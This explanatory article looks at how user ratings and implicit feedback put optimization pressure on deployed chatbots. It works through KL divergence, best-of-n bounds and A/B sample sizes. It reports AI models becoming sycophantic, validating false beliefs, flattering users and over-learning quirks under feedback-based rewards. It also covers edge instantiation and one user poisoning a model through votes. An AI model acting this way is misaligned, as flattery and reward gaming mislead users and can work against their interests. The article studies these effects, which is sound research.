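# How much optimization pressure deployment feedback exerts on production language models

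## How user feedback reaches a deployed model, and how pressure is measured

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Meta AI runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue text it is given. Companies keep changing these models after release. OpenAI shipped five major updates to GPT‑4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in about a year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Between versions, users give the company two kinds of feedback. Explicit feedback is a deliberate rating, such as a thumbs-up. Implicit feedback is behavior that the company treats as a rating, such as continuing a chat or keeping a code edit that an assistant proposed. Either kind counts as deployment feedback if the developer uses it to change the model or to choose the next one.

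Few users of deployed language models rate anything, and developers may train on the ratings they do receive. The resulting optimization pressure could be strong or weak. Even a tiny share of an enormous number of conversations yields a great many ratings, but each rating carries little information and passes through several stages, any of which can weaken its effect, before it changes what a user sees. Determining how strong the pressure is requires describing those stages and choosing a unit to measure it.

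### How developers train a model

Training has two broad stages, pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large corpus. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) reports that the corpus for that model contained more than 10 trillion tokens. The resulting model can continue any kind of text but does not consistently answer questions well. Post-training trains it to do so, starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a broad set of good answers written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model writes responses to a prompt, the training system scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring responses more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely.

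Researchers call the model being trained the policy. For each prompt x, the policy defines a probability distribution π(y|x) over possible responses y. Reinforcement learning moves probability from some responses to others, and every measure of pressure below describes that movement.

A short program can check the answer to an arithmetic problem, but not whether a reply was useful or kind. So developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the rating a response would get, and they use its predictions as scores. With a limited set of ratings, they can then score any number of responses, including ones no person has seen.

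### Four routes from users to the next model

User feedback reaches a deployed model most directly through a reward model trained on that feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at Meta. Its reward model, P[Love], predicts which Meta AI replies will receive a heart emoji from users. During reinforcement learning, the system sampled four responses to a prompt, scored them, and used the highest-scoring one to update the policy. The system also used two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, which were trained on expert annotations, and Meta's researchers set the weight of each reward model. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT‑4o update trained with an added reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and withdrew the update within days.

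In a related case, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that decides which of several models answers each message. OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals that include when users switch models and how often they prefer one response to another. This feedback changes which model answers without changing the models themselves.

Developers can also use ratings earlier, when they select training examples. A company might train its next model to imitate conversations that users liked, or pair a liked response with a disliked one. Companies confirm that they train on user conversations. In its filing for GPT‑5.5, OpenAI reports using interactions with its other products, but not with GPT‑5.5 itself, and names ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, as possible sources. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes similar statements from Google and Mistral. OpenAI also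 warns in ChatGPT's feedback form that it may use the current chat for training. These disclosures don't establish how much ratings determine which conversations are used. Training on a conversation without using ratings does not push the model toward better-rated answers.

Selection can reinforce itself, though. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality happened to favor responses that mentioned such creatures, so they became more common in the model's output. Some of that output went into the supervised fine-tuning data, and the next round of training strengthened the habit. OpenAI's staff designed that reward, so user feedback did not cause the habit, but a reward based on users' ratings could start the same loop.

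In an A/B test, the developer randomly assigns users to two or more versions of a model and compares what they do. OpenAI runs such tests on a small number of users before a full release and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. At this stage, the ratings help decide which finished version ships but don't change the models themselves. A version that pleases users can therefore be chosen even if its training involved no user feedback. Han and colleagues suggest a similar filter that needs no live test, in which the developer runs each candidate on a fixed set of prompts and holds back any for which P[Love] predicts fewer hearts.

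In the last route, users complain, employees investigate, and someone changes the training. The goblin inquiry started with complaints that GPT‑5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI eventually removed the reward responsible and filtered creature words out of its training data. Complaints can also supply test cases. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that a new default model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

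This human route can counteract the ratings. After the GPT‑4o episode, OpenAI built a score for sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It used that score as a reward signal to reduce sycophancy in GPT‑5, whereas thumbs-up data had probably pushed toward more of it. Some effects of user feedback therefore cancel out, so it would be a mistake to add them up as if they were one force.

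### Edge instantiation, and why strength matters

The strength of optimization pressure matters because of a worry called edge instantiation. Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, the source of the term, also appears on the Alignment Forum. It says that when a powerful optimizer maximizes a stated goal, the top-scoring solution tends to lie at an extreme of what is possible, where it no longer resembles what the person had in mind.

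*Edge instantiation* illustrates this with a proposal by Bill Hibbard, an early writer on giving AI systems good values, to train AIs to make humans smile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, replied that the real maximum would be a universe full of microscopic smiley faces. Part of the problem is that the word "smile" is ambiguous, but the goal also counts smiles without constraining their size, so the way to fit in the most is to make each one as small as possible. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the general point that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push unconstrained features to extreme values.

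Patches tend to move the problem elsewhere. For example, an agent told to fill a cauldron might flood the workshop because its goal rewards more water. If it is barred from moving more than 50 kilograms of material, it builds helpers that move the rest. If it gets full marks for four buckets and nothing extra for more, it may still keep pouring, because a flood raises the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%.

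These are thought experiments, and the article presents its claim as a hypothesis. According to the article, the problem is much less severe for agents that are weak optimizers, but it can appear suddenly when an agent gains new options or searches a wider range of solutions. For example, a system may make people happy in the ordinary sense while it has few options, then turn to something grotesque once it has more.

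Mild selection for thumbs-up ratings might favor clear and friendly answers, but unlimited selection would favor whatever text most reliably gets a thumbs-up, even if it is false or bad for the reader. Which of these a company's training is closer to depends on how strongly it selects for those ratings.

### Three measures of optimization pressure

Optimization pressure is how far a process moves a model's outputs toward those that score higher on some signal. That definition contains a distance and a direction. The usual measure, KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), captures the distance:

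KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of ln [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ], over responses y drawn from π

Here π₀ is the starting model and π is the trained one. To compute the KL divergence, one divides the probability of each response from π by its probability under π₀, takes the natural logarithm, and averages the results over π's responses. The result is measured in nats and is 0 for identical models. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the example of drawing responses from π₀ until one falls in an approved set. The KL divergence is then minus the natural logarithm of the chance that a single draw qualifies, so if one response in a hundred qualifies, it is 4.6 nats.

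A second measure restates the distance as an amount of selection. In best-of-n sampling, one draws n responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. The standard expression for the KL divergence between the winners and the original model is

ln n − (n−1)/n

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original model can be calculated using each response's percentile u, from 0 to 1, in the ranking of the original model's responses. A single draw is uniformly distributed over u, and the best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Since the uniform density is 1, n·uⁿ⁻¹ is also the ratio of new to old probability at u. The KL divergence is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over the winners, which equals ln n plus (n−1) times the average of ln u. The average of ln u is −1/n, so the KL divergence is ln n − (n−1)/n.

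The expression is in general only an upper bound, though many papers have treated it as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved this, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound by another method. The first paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely responses, one better than the other. As n grows, the distribution of winning responses stays within ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of the original, while the expression rises without limit. The expression is nearly exact when the model is very unlikely to produce the same response twice in n draws, which is generally true of long chat replies but not of one-word answers.

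| n | KL divergence at most (nats) | Chance that the winner outscores one fresh draw, at most | Perfect rounds of best-of-4 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 1 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 99.9999% | about 10 |

The third column uses another bound from Beirami and colleagues, n/(n+1). The fourth assumes that the model learns to imitate its best-of-4 winners perfectly in each round. The best of four draws from the new model would then match the best of sixteen from the old one, and ten such rounds would match the best of 4¹⁰, slightly over a million. Real updates fall well short of perfect imitation, and developers usually add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from a reference model. Still, Meta's training ran for something like 10,000 steps, and the "4" in its best-of-4 describes only one step, so it is a poor measure of the total selection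 applied to the finished model.

The equivalent n also matters for edge instantiation, because best-of-n can multiply the probability of any one response by at most n. This follows from the formula Beirami and colleagues give for the winners' probabilities. If the old model gives a bizarre response once in a million times and the reward model ranks it above all others, best-of-4 would produce it about four times in a million, and best-of-a-million would produce it 63% of the time.

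For a model trained with reinforcement learning, one can reverse the conversion to find the n that gives the same KL divergence. For large values, n is roughly e raised to the power KL + 1, so 10 nats corresponds to an n of about 60,000. The comparison is loose because, as OpenAI puts it, "not all nats are equal." In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reinforcement learning requires far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain in score, and they warn against using KL to compare the two methods. Some of the divergence may be unrelated to the reward.

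The third measure counts how often a named behavior occurs before and after training, instead of measuring distance. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) gives the exact rule for one training step, which is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If a behavior can be identified from the text alone, the change in its average level equals the covariance between the behavior and the factor by which the update multiplied each response's probability. For example, if 1% of responses flatter the user, and an update makes those responses 1.5 times as likely on average, flattery rises by half a percentage point.

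Training can strengthen a behavior that the reward does not directly target. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a user's hint in the prompt and a reward for correct answers only. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. When they were right a quarter of the time or less, or when training included no hints, changing the hint had almost no effect on the trained model's answers. With four options, a hint that is right a quarter of the time is no more accurate than a random guess, so following it did not increase the reward. The covariance rule matched the measured change to within 0.033 in every condition, but it is an accounting identity and cannot be used to predict where a long training run will end.

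Counting behaviors also works on live products. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose 175% after the launch of GPT‑5.1. Early A/B tests of GPT‑5 showed sycophancy down 69% among free users and 75% among paying users, compared with the latest GPT‑4o. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card describes a way to count behaviors before release, in which the new model rewrites the final reply in recent conversations with the previous model and the results are labeled automatically. All such counts cover only behaviors that someone has thought to look for.

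KL divergence needs no such list, but it doesn't distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. Suppose training raises the rate of some behavior from one response in 10,000 to one in 100 and otherwise leaves the model's proportions alone. The KL divergence is less than 0.04 nats, a small fraction of what best-of-4 can produce. It is the same whether the behavior is a cheerful sign-off, which hardly anyone will mind, or telling people to stop taking their medication, which a service that gives 100 million replies a day would now do a million times a day instead of 10,000. Gao and colleagues noted that very small but well-aimed changes could alter a policy's behavior substantially while adding little KL divergence. An average over all prompts can also hide a concentrated change. ChatGPT's Nerdy personality, for example, accounted for 2.5% of its responses but two thirds of its mentions of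 goblins.

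## How many users rate, and how much a sparse rating can say

By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day. That figure appears in United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, an article about *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). In August 2025 OpenAI put the number above 3 billion, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users, Up 4x From Last Year*. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, so each sent a little over four messages a day on average.

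The services have grown since. More than 1 billion people now use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) also finds that users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. Three billion is therefore probably too low for ChatGPT in late 2026, so it is a cautious number to use in calculations.

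If ChatGPT's users behaved like Meta's, they would rate very few of those messages. Han and colleagues report that about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages receive a Love reaction. The rate may be low partly because the user has to press and hold on the reply and then pick the heart. Companies seldom publish the equivalent rates for thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which might get more use when they are visible under every reply. Another product's rate could easily be ten times higher or lower.

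If users rated 0.1% of messages, 3 billion messages a day would still produce 3 million ratings. Meta's training data for its P[Love] reward model included about 100,000 loved replies. At that rate, collecting as many ratings would take about 100 million messages, which ChatGPT handles in about 48 minutes. A product with 100,000 messages a day would need almost three years.

### Implicit feedback

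Every reply produces implicit feedback, such as whether the user writes again, asks for a new version, or keeps a suggested code edit. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) lists the signals that Meta tried for its AI chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They included Love reactions, thumbs, written comments, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes of a reply. Only a tiny minority of replies get a Love reaction, but the continuation signal covers every reply.

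Meta used two of these signals, continuation and thumbs-up, to select training examples. Daily traffic was too large to train on in full, so the company removed near-duplicate prompts and limited each character to at most 3% of the conversations.

Users also comment on a reply in their next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, measured how often this happens by labeling every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections. They counted praise as positive feedback. Negative feedback included pointing out an error, rephrasing the request, and asking for something the reply had left out, such as labels on a chart's axis.

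WildChat is a collection of logs from people who got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their chats. In a random sample of 34 WildChat conversations, 165 of the 179 follow-up messages (92%) contained feedback. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, 106 of 148 did (72%), but those conversations came from a set that earlier researchers had labeled as containing feedback.

These shares are hundreds of times larger than Meta's 0.1%, but Meta's figure is a share of all replies, while Liu and colleagues' figures are shares of follow-up messages. Every conversation they labeled had at least one follow-up, so users who read the first answer and left aren't counted. Thirty-four conversations is also a small sample, and the definition of feedback is broad. Still, even a tenth of the rate they found would be far above the rate of Love reactions.

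A company with billions of messages can't label them by hand, and automatic labeling misses much of the feedback. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, label the same conversations. It found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Today's models would presumably do better.

The measured balance of praise and complaint also varies widely between studies. Positive feedback was rare in the conversations that Liu and colleagues labeled. But eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) reports that, by mid-2025, an automated classifier detected positive follow-ups on ChatGPT more than four times as often as negative ones, and seven times as often in conversations about self-expression. Better models may explain some of the difference, but the definitions probably matter too. Someone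 who politely asks for axis labels has given negative feedback under Liu and colleagues' scheme, while a classifier designed to detect satisfaction might not label the message as a complaint.

### The information in a rating

Information theory gives a ceiling on what a reaction can reveal. Its unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely (about 0.69 nats). If users react to a share p of messages, then the average information per message is at most

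H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)

For p = 0.001, a heart carries log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, but appears only once in a thousand messages, so it contributes an average of 0.0100 bits per message. The absence of a heart is far more common but so predictable that it adds only 0.0014 bits. Together they give 0.0114 bits per message, or about 11,400 bits per million messages. An expert who picks the better of two replies supplies at most one bit, so the reactions to a million messages can't carry more information than about 11,400 such choices at one bit each.

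The real amount of information is much lower than the ceiling, which assumes that the conversation fully determines whether the user reacts. Whether someone leaves a heart also depends on their mood and habits. Suppose that half of a chatbot's replies are warm and half are plain, and that warm replies get a heart 0.15% of the time while plain ones get it 0.05% of the time. Even with this threefold difference, knowing whether a reply got a heart provides, on average, only about 0.00019 bits of information about whether it was warm or plain. A million messages then yield about 190 bits, one sixtieth of the ceiling.

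But a company can learn that its users like warmth from only a few bits, because whether they do is a single yes-or-no question. With rates of 0.15% and 0.05%, about 16,000 replies of each kind would usually be enough to show the difference, and ChatGPT sends that many in about a second.

Optimization pressure can be strong even when ratings supply few bits. Ratings help determine the direction in which training moves the model, while the training settings largely determine how far it moves. Once a reward model has learned that warm replies get more heart reactions, the developer can use it to score every reply and choose how strongly to optimize for that score.

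Sparse ratings limit how specifically a model can learn what users like. Singling out one response among a million equally likely ones takes about 20 bits of information about that response. If a chatbot gives some bizarre reply once in a million messages, a service with 3 billion messages a day produces it 3,000 times a day and, at the ordinary rate, collects about three hearts for it. Even if users love the reply, the ratings would contain very little direct evidence of that. A reward model can still give it a high score, but mostly by extrapolating from more common replies.

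### The messages needed to detect a change

Companies also use ratings to compare versions of a model in A/B tests, and here too the rarity of ratings has a calculable cost. Suppose the old version gets hearts at rate p₁ and the new one at rate p₂. The usual standard is a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed and catches a real change 80% of the time. The number of messages it needs in each arm (the group of users who get one version) is approximately

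n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a 10% relative rise, from 0.1% to 0.11%, takes an n of about 1.6 million messages per arm. At that size, the old model gets about 1,650 hearts and the new one about 165 more. Chance typically shifts the difference between the arms by about 59 hearts, so the rise is 2.8 times the noise, which is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84 that the test requires. Detecting a 1% rise takes about 160 million messages per arm, because a change one tenth as large needs roughly a hundred times as much data.

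The same calculation works for other rates:

| Share of messages with the signal | Information per million messages, at most | Messages per arm to detect a 10% relative change | Messages per arm to detect a 1% relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,500 bits | 16 million | 1.6 billion |
| 0.1% | 11,400 bits | 1.6 million | 160 million |
| 1% | 81,000 bits | 160,000 | 16 million |
| 10% | 469,000 bits | 15,000 | 1.4 million |
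| 50% | 1,000,000 bits | 1,600 | 160,000 |

The formula underestimates the required sample size because it treats every message as independent. A/B tests assign whole users to a version, and some users leave hearts often while most never do. If each user sends 30 messages during a test and the correlation between reactions from the same user is 0.05 (an invented but plausible value), the required sample is about 2.5 times as large.

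In Meta's test, Han and colleagues compared two models trained on Love reactions with a baseline, using at least 1 million prompts per arm, and measured increases of 9.7% and 28%. If the messages were independent, a test with exactly 1 million prompts per arm would almost always detect a 28% rise, but would detect a 10% rise only about 59% of the time. The actual arms may have been larger, since the paper gives only a minimum.

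These numbers are small for the largest services. Two arms of 1.6 million messages are about 0.1% of ChatGPT's daily volume. A test for a 1% change would use about a tenth of one day's messages, so it would take a little over two days even if OpenAI put only 5% of its traffic into it. The practical limit is a change of around 0.1%, which would take all of ChatGPT's traffic for about ten days to detect.

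A product with 100,000 messages a day would need all of its traffic for about 33 days to detect a 10% change in Love reactions, and for more than eight years to detect a 1% change. A small company that updated its model as often as OpenAI updated GPT‑4o could detect only large effects before its next update. Such a company has a strong reason to use implicit feedback instead. If users continue the conversation after half of all replies, it could detect a 10% change in that rate with 1,600 messages per arm, which it would collect within an hour.

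So sparse ratings seriously limit small products but are only a minor limit on the largest. At ChatGPT's scale, even a rate of 0.01% would leave 300,000 ratings a day, and about 1% of a day's traffic would be enough to detect a 10% change.

### Rare topics and slow signals

Even a very large service collects few ratings on rare topics. If one message in a million concerns some rare medical condition, ChatGPT gets about 3,000 such messages a day, and at Meta's rate about three of the replies would receive a heart. Detecting a 10% change in how often those replies receive a heart would take three years. Ratings can therefore strongly influence traits that appear in every conversation, such as warmth, length or the use of emoji, while providing almost no direct evidence about how the model handles an unusual situation. Training that makes replies warmer everywhere will probably make replies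 about the rare condition warmer too, but the few people who asked about it will have had little influence on that change.

When ratings are this sparse, a few determined voters can outweigh everyone else. If a topic collects three hearts a day, one person who leaves ten supplies most of the data. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hilel and colleagues found that a single user who could only write prompts and vote on the replies could lastingly change the knowledge and behavior of a model later trained on those votes. The average amount of feedback per message is therefore a poor guide to how much a particular set of votes can change a model, at least when the developer doesn't filter them.

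Some signals are slow as well as scarce, and having more users doesn't make them arrive sooner. Retention is the main example. Han and colleagues count a Meta AI user as retained if they are active between 8 and 14 days after their first day, so each new user provides one outcome, and the company waits up to two weeks for it. A person who sends four messages a day will have received more than 50 replies by then, and the company can't tell from the outcome which of them made the person stay. A heart applies to one reply and usually arrives during the conversation. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model. A company that wants to train for retention will therefore tend to rely on a quicker substitute, which will be the source of the pressure on the model.

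## Noise, and the bias in who rates and when

A service with billions of messages can detect very small changes in how often people click, but more data doesn't always help to determine whether more clicks mean better replies.

### Errors that shrink with scale and errors that don't

Random error comes from accidents, such as a user tapping the wrong button or being in a good mood. These affect good and bad replies alike, so they tend to cancel out. If a share p of n replies gets a heart, the typical random error in that share is √(p(1−p)/n), so quadrupling the number of replies halves it.

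Systematic error, or bias, comes from anything that makes clicks favor one kind of reply regardless of how much people like it. It doesn't depend on n. The expected squared error of an estimate is

bias² + variance / n

so at a very large service almost all the remaining error is bias.

Suppose a chatbot gives both warm and plain replies, and 60% of users like each kind. Users who like a warm reply leave a heart 0.3% of the time, while those who like a plain one do so 0.1% of the time, perhaps because a heart seems a more natural response to warmth. If nobody else leaves hearts, 0.18% of warm replies get one, compared with 0.06% of plain replies.

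| Replies of each kind | Hearts for warm replies | Hearts for plain replies | Ratio, with typical random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 18 | 6 | 3 ± 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,800 | 600 | 3 ± 0.14 |
| 100,000,000 | 180,000 | 60,000 | 3 ± 0.014 |

Users like the two kinds of reply equally, so an unbiased measure would give a ratio of 1. With 10,000 replies of each kind, an analyst might still suspect that the difference in hearts was due to chance. With 100 million, the company can be almost certain that warm replies get three times as many hearts, and if it treats hearts as a measure of liking, it will wrongly be almost certain that users prefer warm replies. A reward model trained on these hearts would favor warmth, and so would any policy trained against that model.

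Random error does much less damage than bias. If 30% of ratings pointed the wrong way at random, the better of two replies would still score higher on average, but the measured gap between them would shrink to 40% of its true size, and detecting it would take about six times as many ratings.

In a test at Meta, reward models trained on noisy labels did about as well as those trained on unanimous ones. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge which of two replies was more engaging. They trained one reward model only on pairs where all three agreed, and another on every pair, using one randomly chosen annotator's label for each. On test pairs with unanimous labels, the two models were right 70.9% and 71.0% of the time, compared with 66.8% for an untrained baseline. On test pairs with a single annotator's label, neither beat the baseline's 59.0% by much more than a point, because those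 labels were too noisy to measure the improvement. The test couldn't detect a bias that all three annotators shared, though, and the annotators were following guidelines, which ordinary users don't.

### Training on what users write back

Users' comments in later messages can show what was wrong with a reply, which a thumbs-down can't. Liu and colleagues tested whether these comments help in training. They used GPT-4o-mini to find replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat that had drawn complaints, and then to write new replies. They gave it only the user's request in one condition, and added the old reply and the complaint in the other. They then fine-tuned two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations per condition. GPT-4 graded the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-turn questions, and on 500 longer, harder questions from real users in WildBench.

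| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench score, without → with the complaint | WildBench score, without → with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Including the complaint helped in three of four cases on the short questions and hurt in all four on the hard ones. One explanation the researchers offer is that WildBench requests are already specific, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow the stated ones less closely.

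They also tried KTO, a cruder method that makes praised replies more likely and criticized ones less likely without using what the user wrote. This is closer to training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Vicuna's WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS feedback and to 24.3 with WildChat feedback, while its MT-Bench score hardly changed. Mistral, which started much lower, improved on MT-Bench with both sources, but on WildBench it improved substantially only with WildChat feedback. The largest gains in the study came without feedback, when Mistral learned from GPT-4o-mini's answers to randomly chosen requests. Its WildBench score rose from −19.0 to 49.0 with LMSYS requests and to 56.2 with WildChat requests.

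These results probably understate what a company could do with its own users' comments. The automatic labeler made many mistakes, so some of the noise came from the labeler rather than from users. The comments were also about other models' replies, and the models trained on them were small and are now old.

Better labeling wouldn't fix the problem with praise, however. In both collections, the requests that preceded praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. The researchers read examples and found users praising the model for going along with inappropriate requests. Some LMSYS users seemed to be using praise to coax the model into further harmful answers.

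The meaning of praise also depended on who was using the product. Praise followed the best-written requests in WildChat, where people mostly did everyday tasks, but the worst-written ones in LMSYS, where people came to test models. A rule that promotes praised replies would therefore push a model in different directions on the two services, even with unlimited data from both.

### When users click

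Meta's team found further biases when it trained models to predict how users would react to its chat characters. Nie and colleagues describe four and conclude that these biases made the models unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning.

Delay is one source of bias. Users often leave a clarifying question unrated and give a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that follows. A model trained on those clicks learns to give long answers instead of asking clarifying questions, even when the question made the answer good.

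Another bias arises because users tend to leave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation. Replies there are full of thanks and good wishes, so a model trained on these ratings learns to score pleasantries highly. Meta's researchers link this to the sycophancy OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

The ratio of likes to dislikes also differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. If 95% of rated role-play replies get a thumbs-up but only 70% of rated images do, a model can predict ratings fairly well by recognizing the activity and ignoring the quality of the output.

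Finally, the models relied too heavily on the mood of earlier turns. If a user has been cheerful for ten messages, a thumbs-up is likely, but their mood is weak evidence of how good the latest reply is.

These biases probably don't all affect the policy equally. Reinforcement learning often compares several replies to the same prompt, and the activity and the earlier mood are the same for all of them, so their effect on the score mostly cancels out unless a reply can steer the chat toward a better-rated activity. They matter more when a developer uses the scores to choose between whole conversations, because the chosen set could fill up with role-play. Reinforcement learning is most likely to amplify the biases toward length and flattery, because these are properties of the reply itself and the policy can score higher by producing more of them.

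Meta responded by giving the main role in its reward to the judgments of trained annotators, whose data it could control more closely.

### Conversations that users like and may later regret

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has unusually detailed evidence on what users favor when they rate responses thumbs up or thumbs down. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could give users false beliefs or in which users hand their moral judgments or personal decisions over to Claude. Examples include Claude confirming a user's belief that they are being persecuted, declaring a user's spouse a narcissist, and writing every message a user sends to a romantic interest.

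The researchers used a language model to classify 563,612 interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Of the ratings, 79.8% were thumbs-up. The share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, whether they involved false beliefs, moral judgments or personal decisions. The pattern held across topics, so it doesn't arise only because people who discuss relationships rate more generously than people who write code.

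The result changed when the conversation contained signs that harm had already happened. The thumbs-up share was well below the baseline when users had taken on judgments that weren't their own or had acted against their values, for example by sending a message Claude drafted and then coming back to say that it "wasn't me". The share stayed above the baseline when users had adopted false beliefs. Most of those users still held the belief, so they had no reason to be unhappy with Claude.

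The low ratings partly reflect how the researchers identified these cases, since the signs of harm often included expressions of regret. The finding on moral judgments is also weaker than the one on actions, because the researchers found no confirmed example to check that classifier against. Still, the contrast suggests a problem with when people rate. Someone who asks for a message to an ex-partner may click thumbs-up when the draft appears and regret sending it the next day. Unless they go back and change the rating, the company will record a success.

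People also choose whether to rate. Anthropic notes in its summary of the study that raters may not be representative and probably flag very helpful and very bad conversations more often than ordinary ones. By November 2025, about 1 in 20 rated interactions had mild potential for distorting the user's beliefs, compared with about 1 in 60 in general traffic a month later. The paper cautions against comparing such rates directly, but a threefold gap suggests that people rate an unusual selection of conversations.

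The 79.8% therefore doesn't measure how many users are satisfied. It corresponds to 57% satisfaction if satisfied users are three times as likely to click as dissatisfied ones, and to 92% if dissatisfied users are three times as likely to click. The rise in the thumbs-up share from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025 is just as hard to interpret. It might mean that Claude improved, but Sharma and colleagues point out that better models also draw less feedback about basic failures, which changes the mix of conversations that people rate.

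The ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious Claude. People who want validation might simply be generous raters.

Whether this bias reaches a finished model depends on how the developer uses the ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model (a reward model that predicts which reply people would prefer) trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to tempt a model into disempowering replies, sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had the preference model pick the best from sets of up to 32. Picking from larger sets didn't change the share of disempowering replies much. The preference model didn't show the strong bias of the raw thumbs ratings, but it didn't select against disempowering replies much either.

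Best-of-32 amounts to at most 2.5 nats, so heavier training might amplify a bias too small to notice here. The language model that graded the replies was also inconsistent, and some replies it counted as disempowering may not have been bad. In one example, a tired user who had a deadline and hadn't eaten all day asked Claude to "just decide for me". The preference model gave 0.84 to a reply that told the user exactly what to do, and −0.14 to one that gave much the same advice but handed the decision back. Many people would also prefer the first reply.

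### Experiments on sycophantic answers

Experiments can separate what people like from who chooses to give a rating, because researchers ask every participant for one. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Half got a sycophantic version, which endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

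In all three experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, under the same title, covers two of the experiments and reports a 9% rise in rated quality in both. In the live chats, the rise was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. Judging by the reported margin of error, a person who talked to the sycophantic version would give a higher rating than a person who talked to the other version about 59% of the time. A reward model could still learn a preference this slight from millions of ratings.

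The same live chats left people 25% more convinced they were in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship, so the higher-rated version arguably gave worse advice.

People also choose sycophantic AI when they can compare it with alternatives. In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI and picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. They picked the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice, so the result might depend on which question users are asked.

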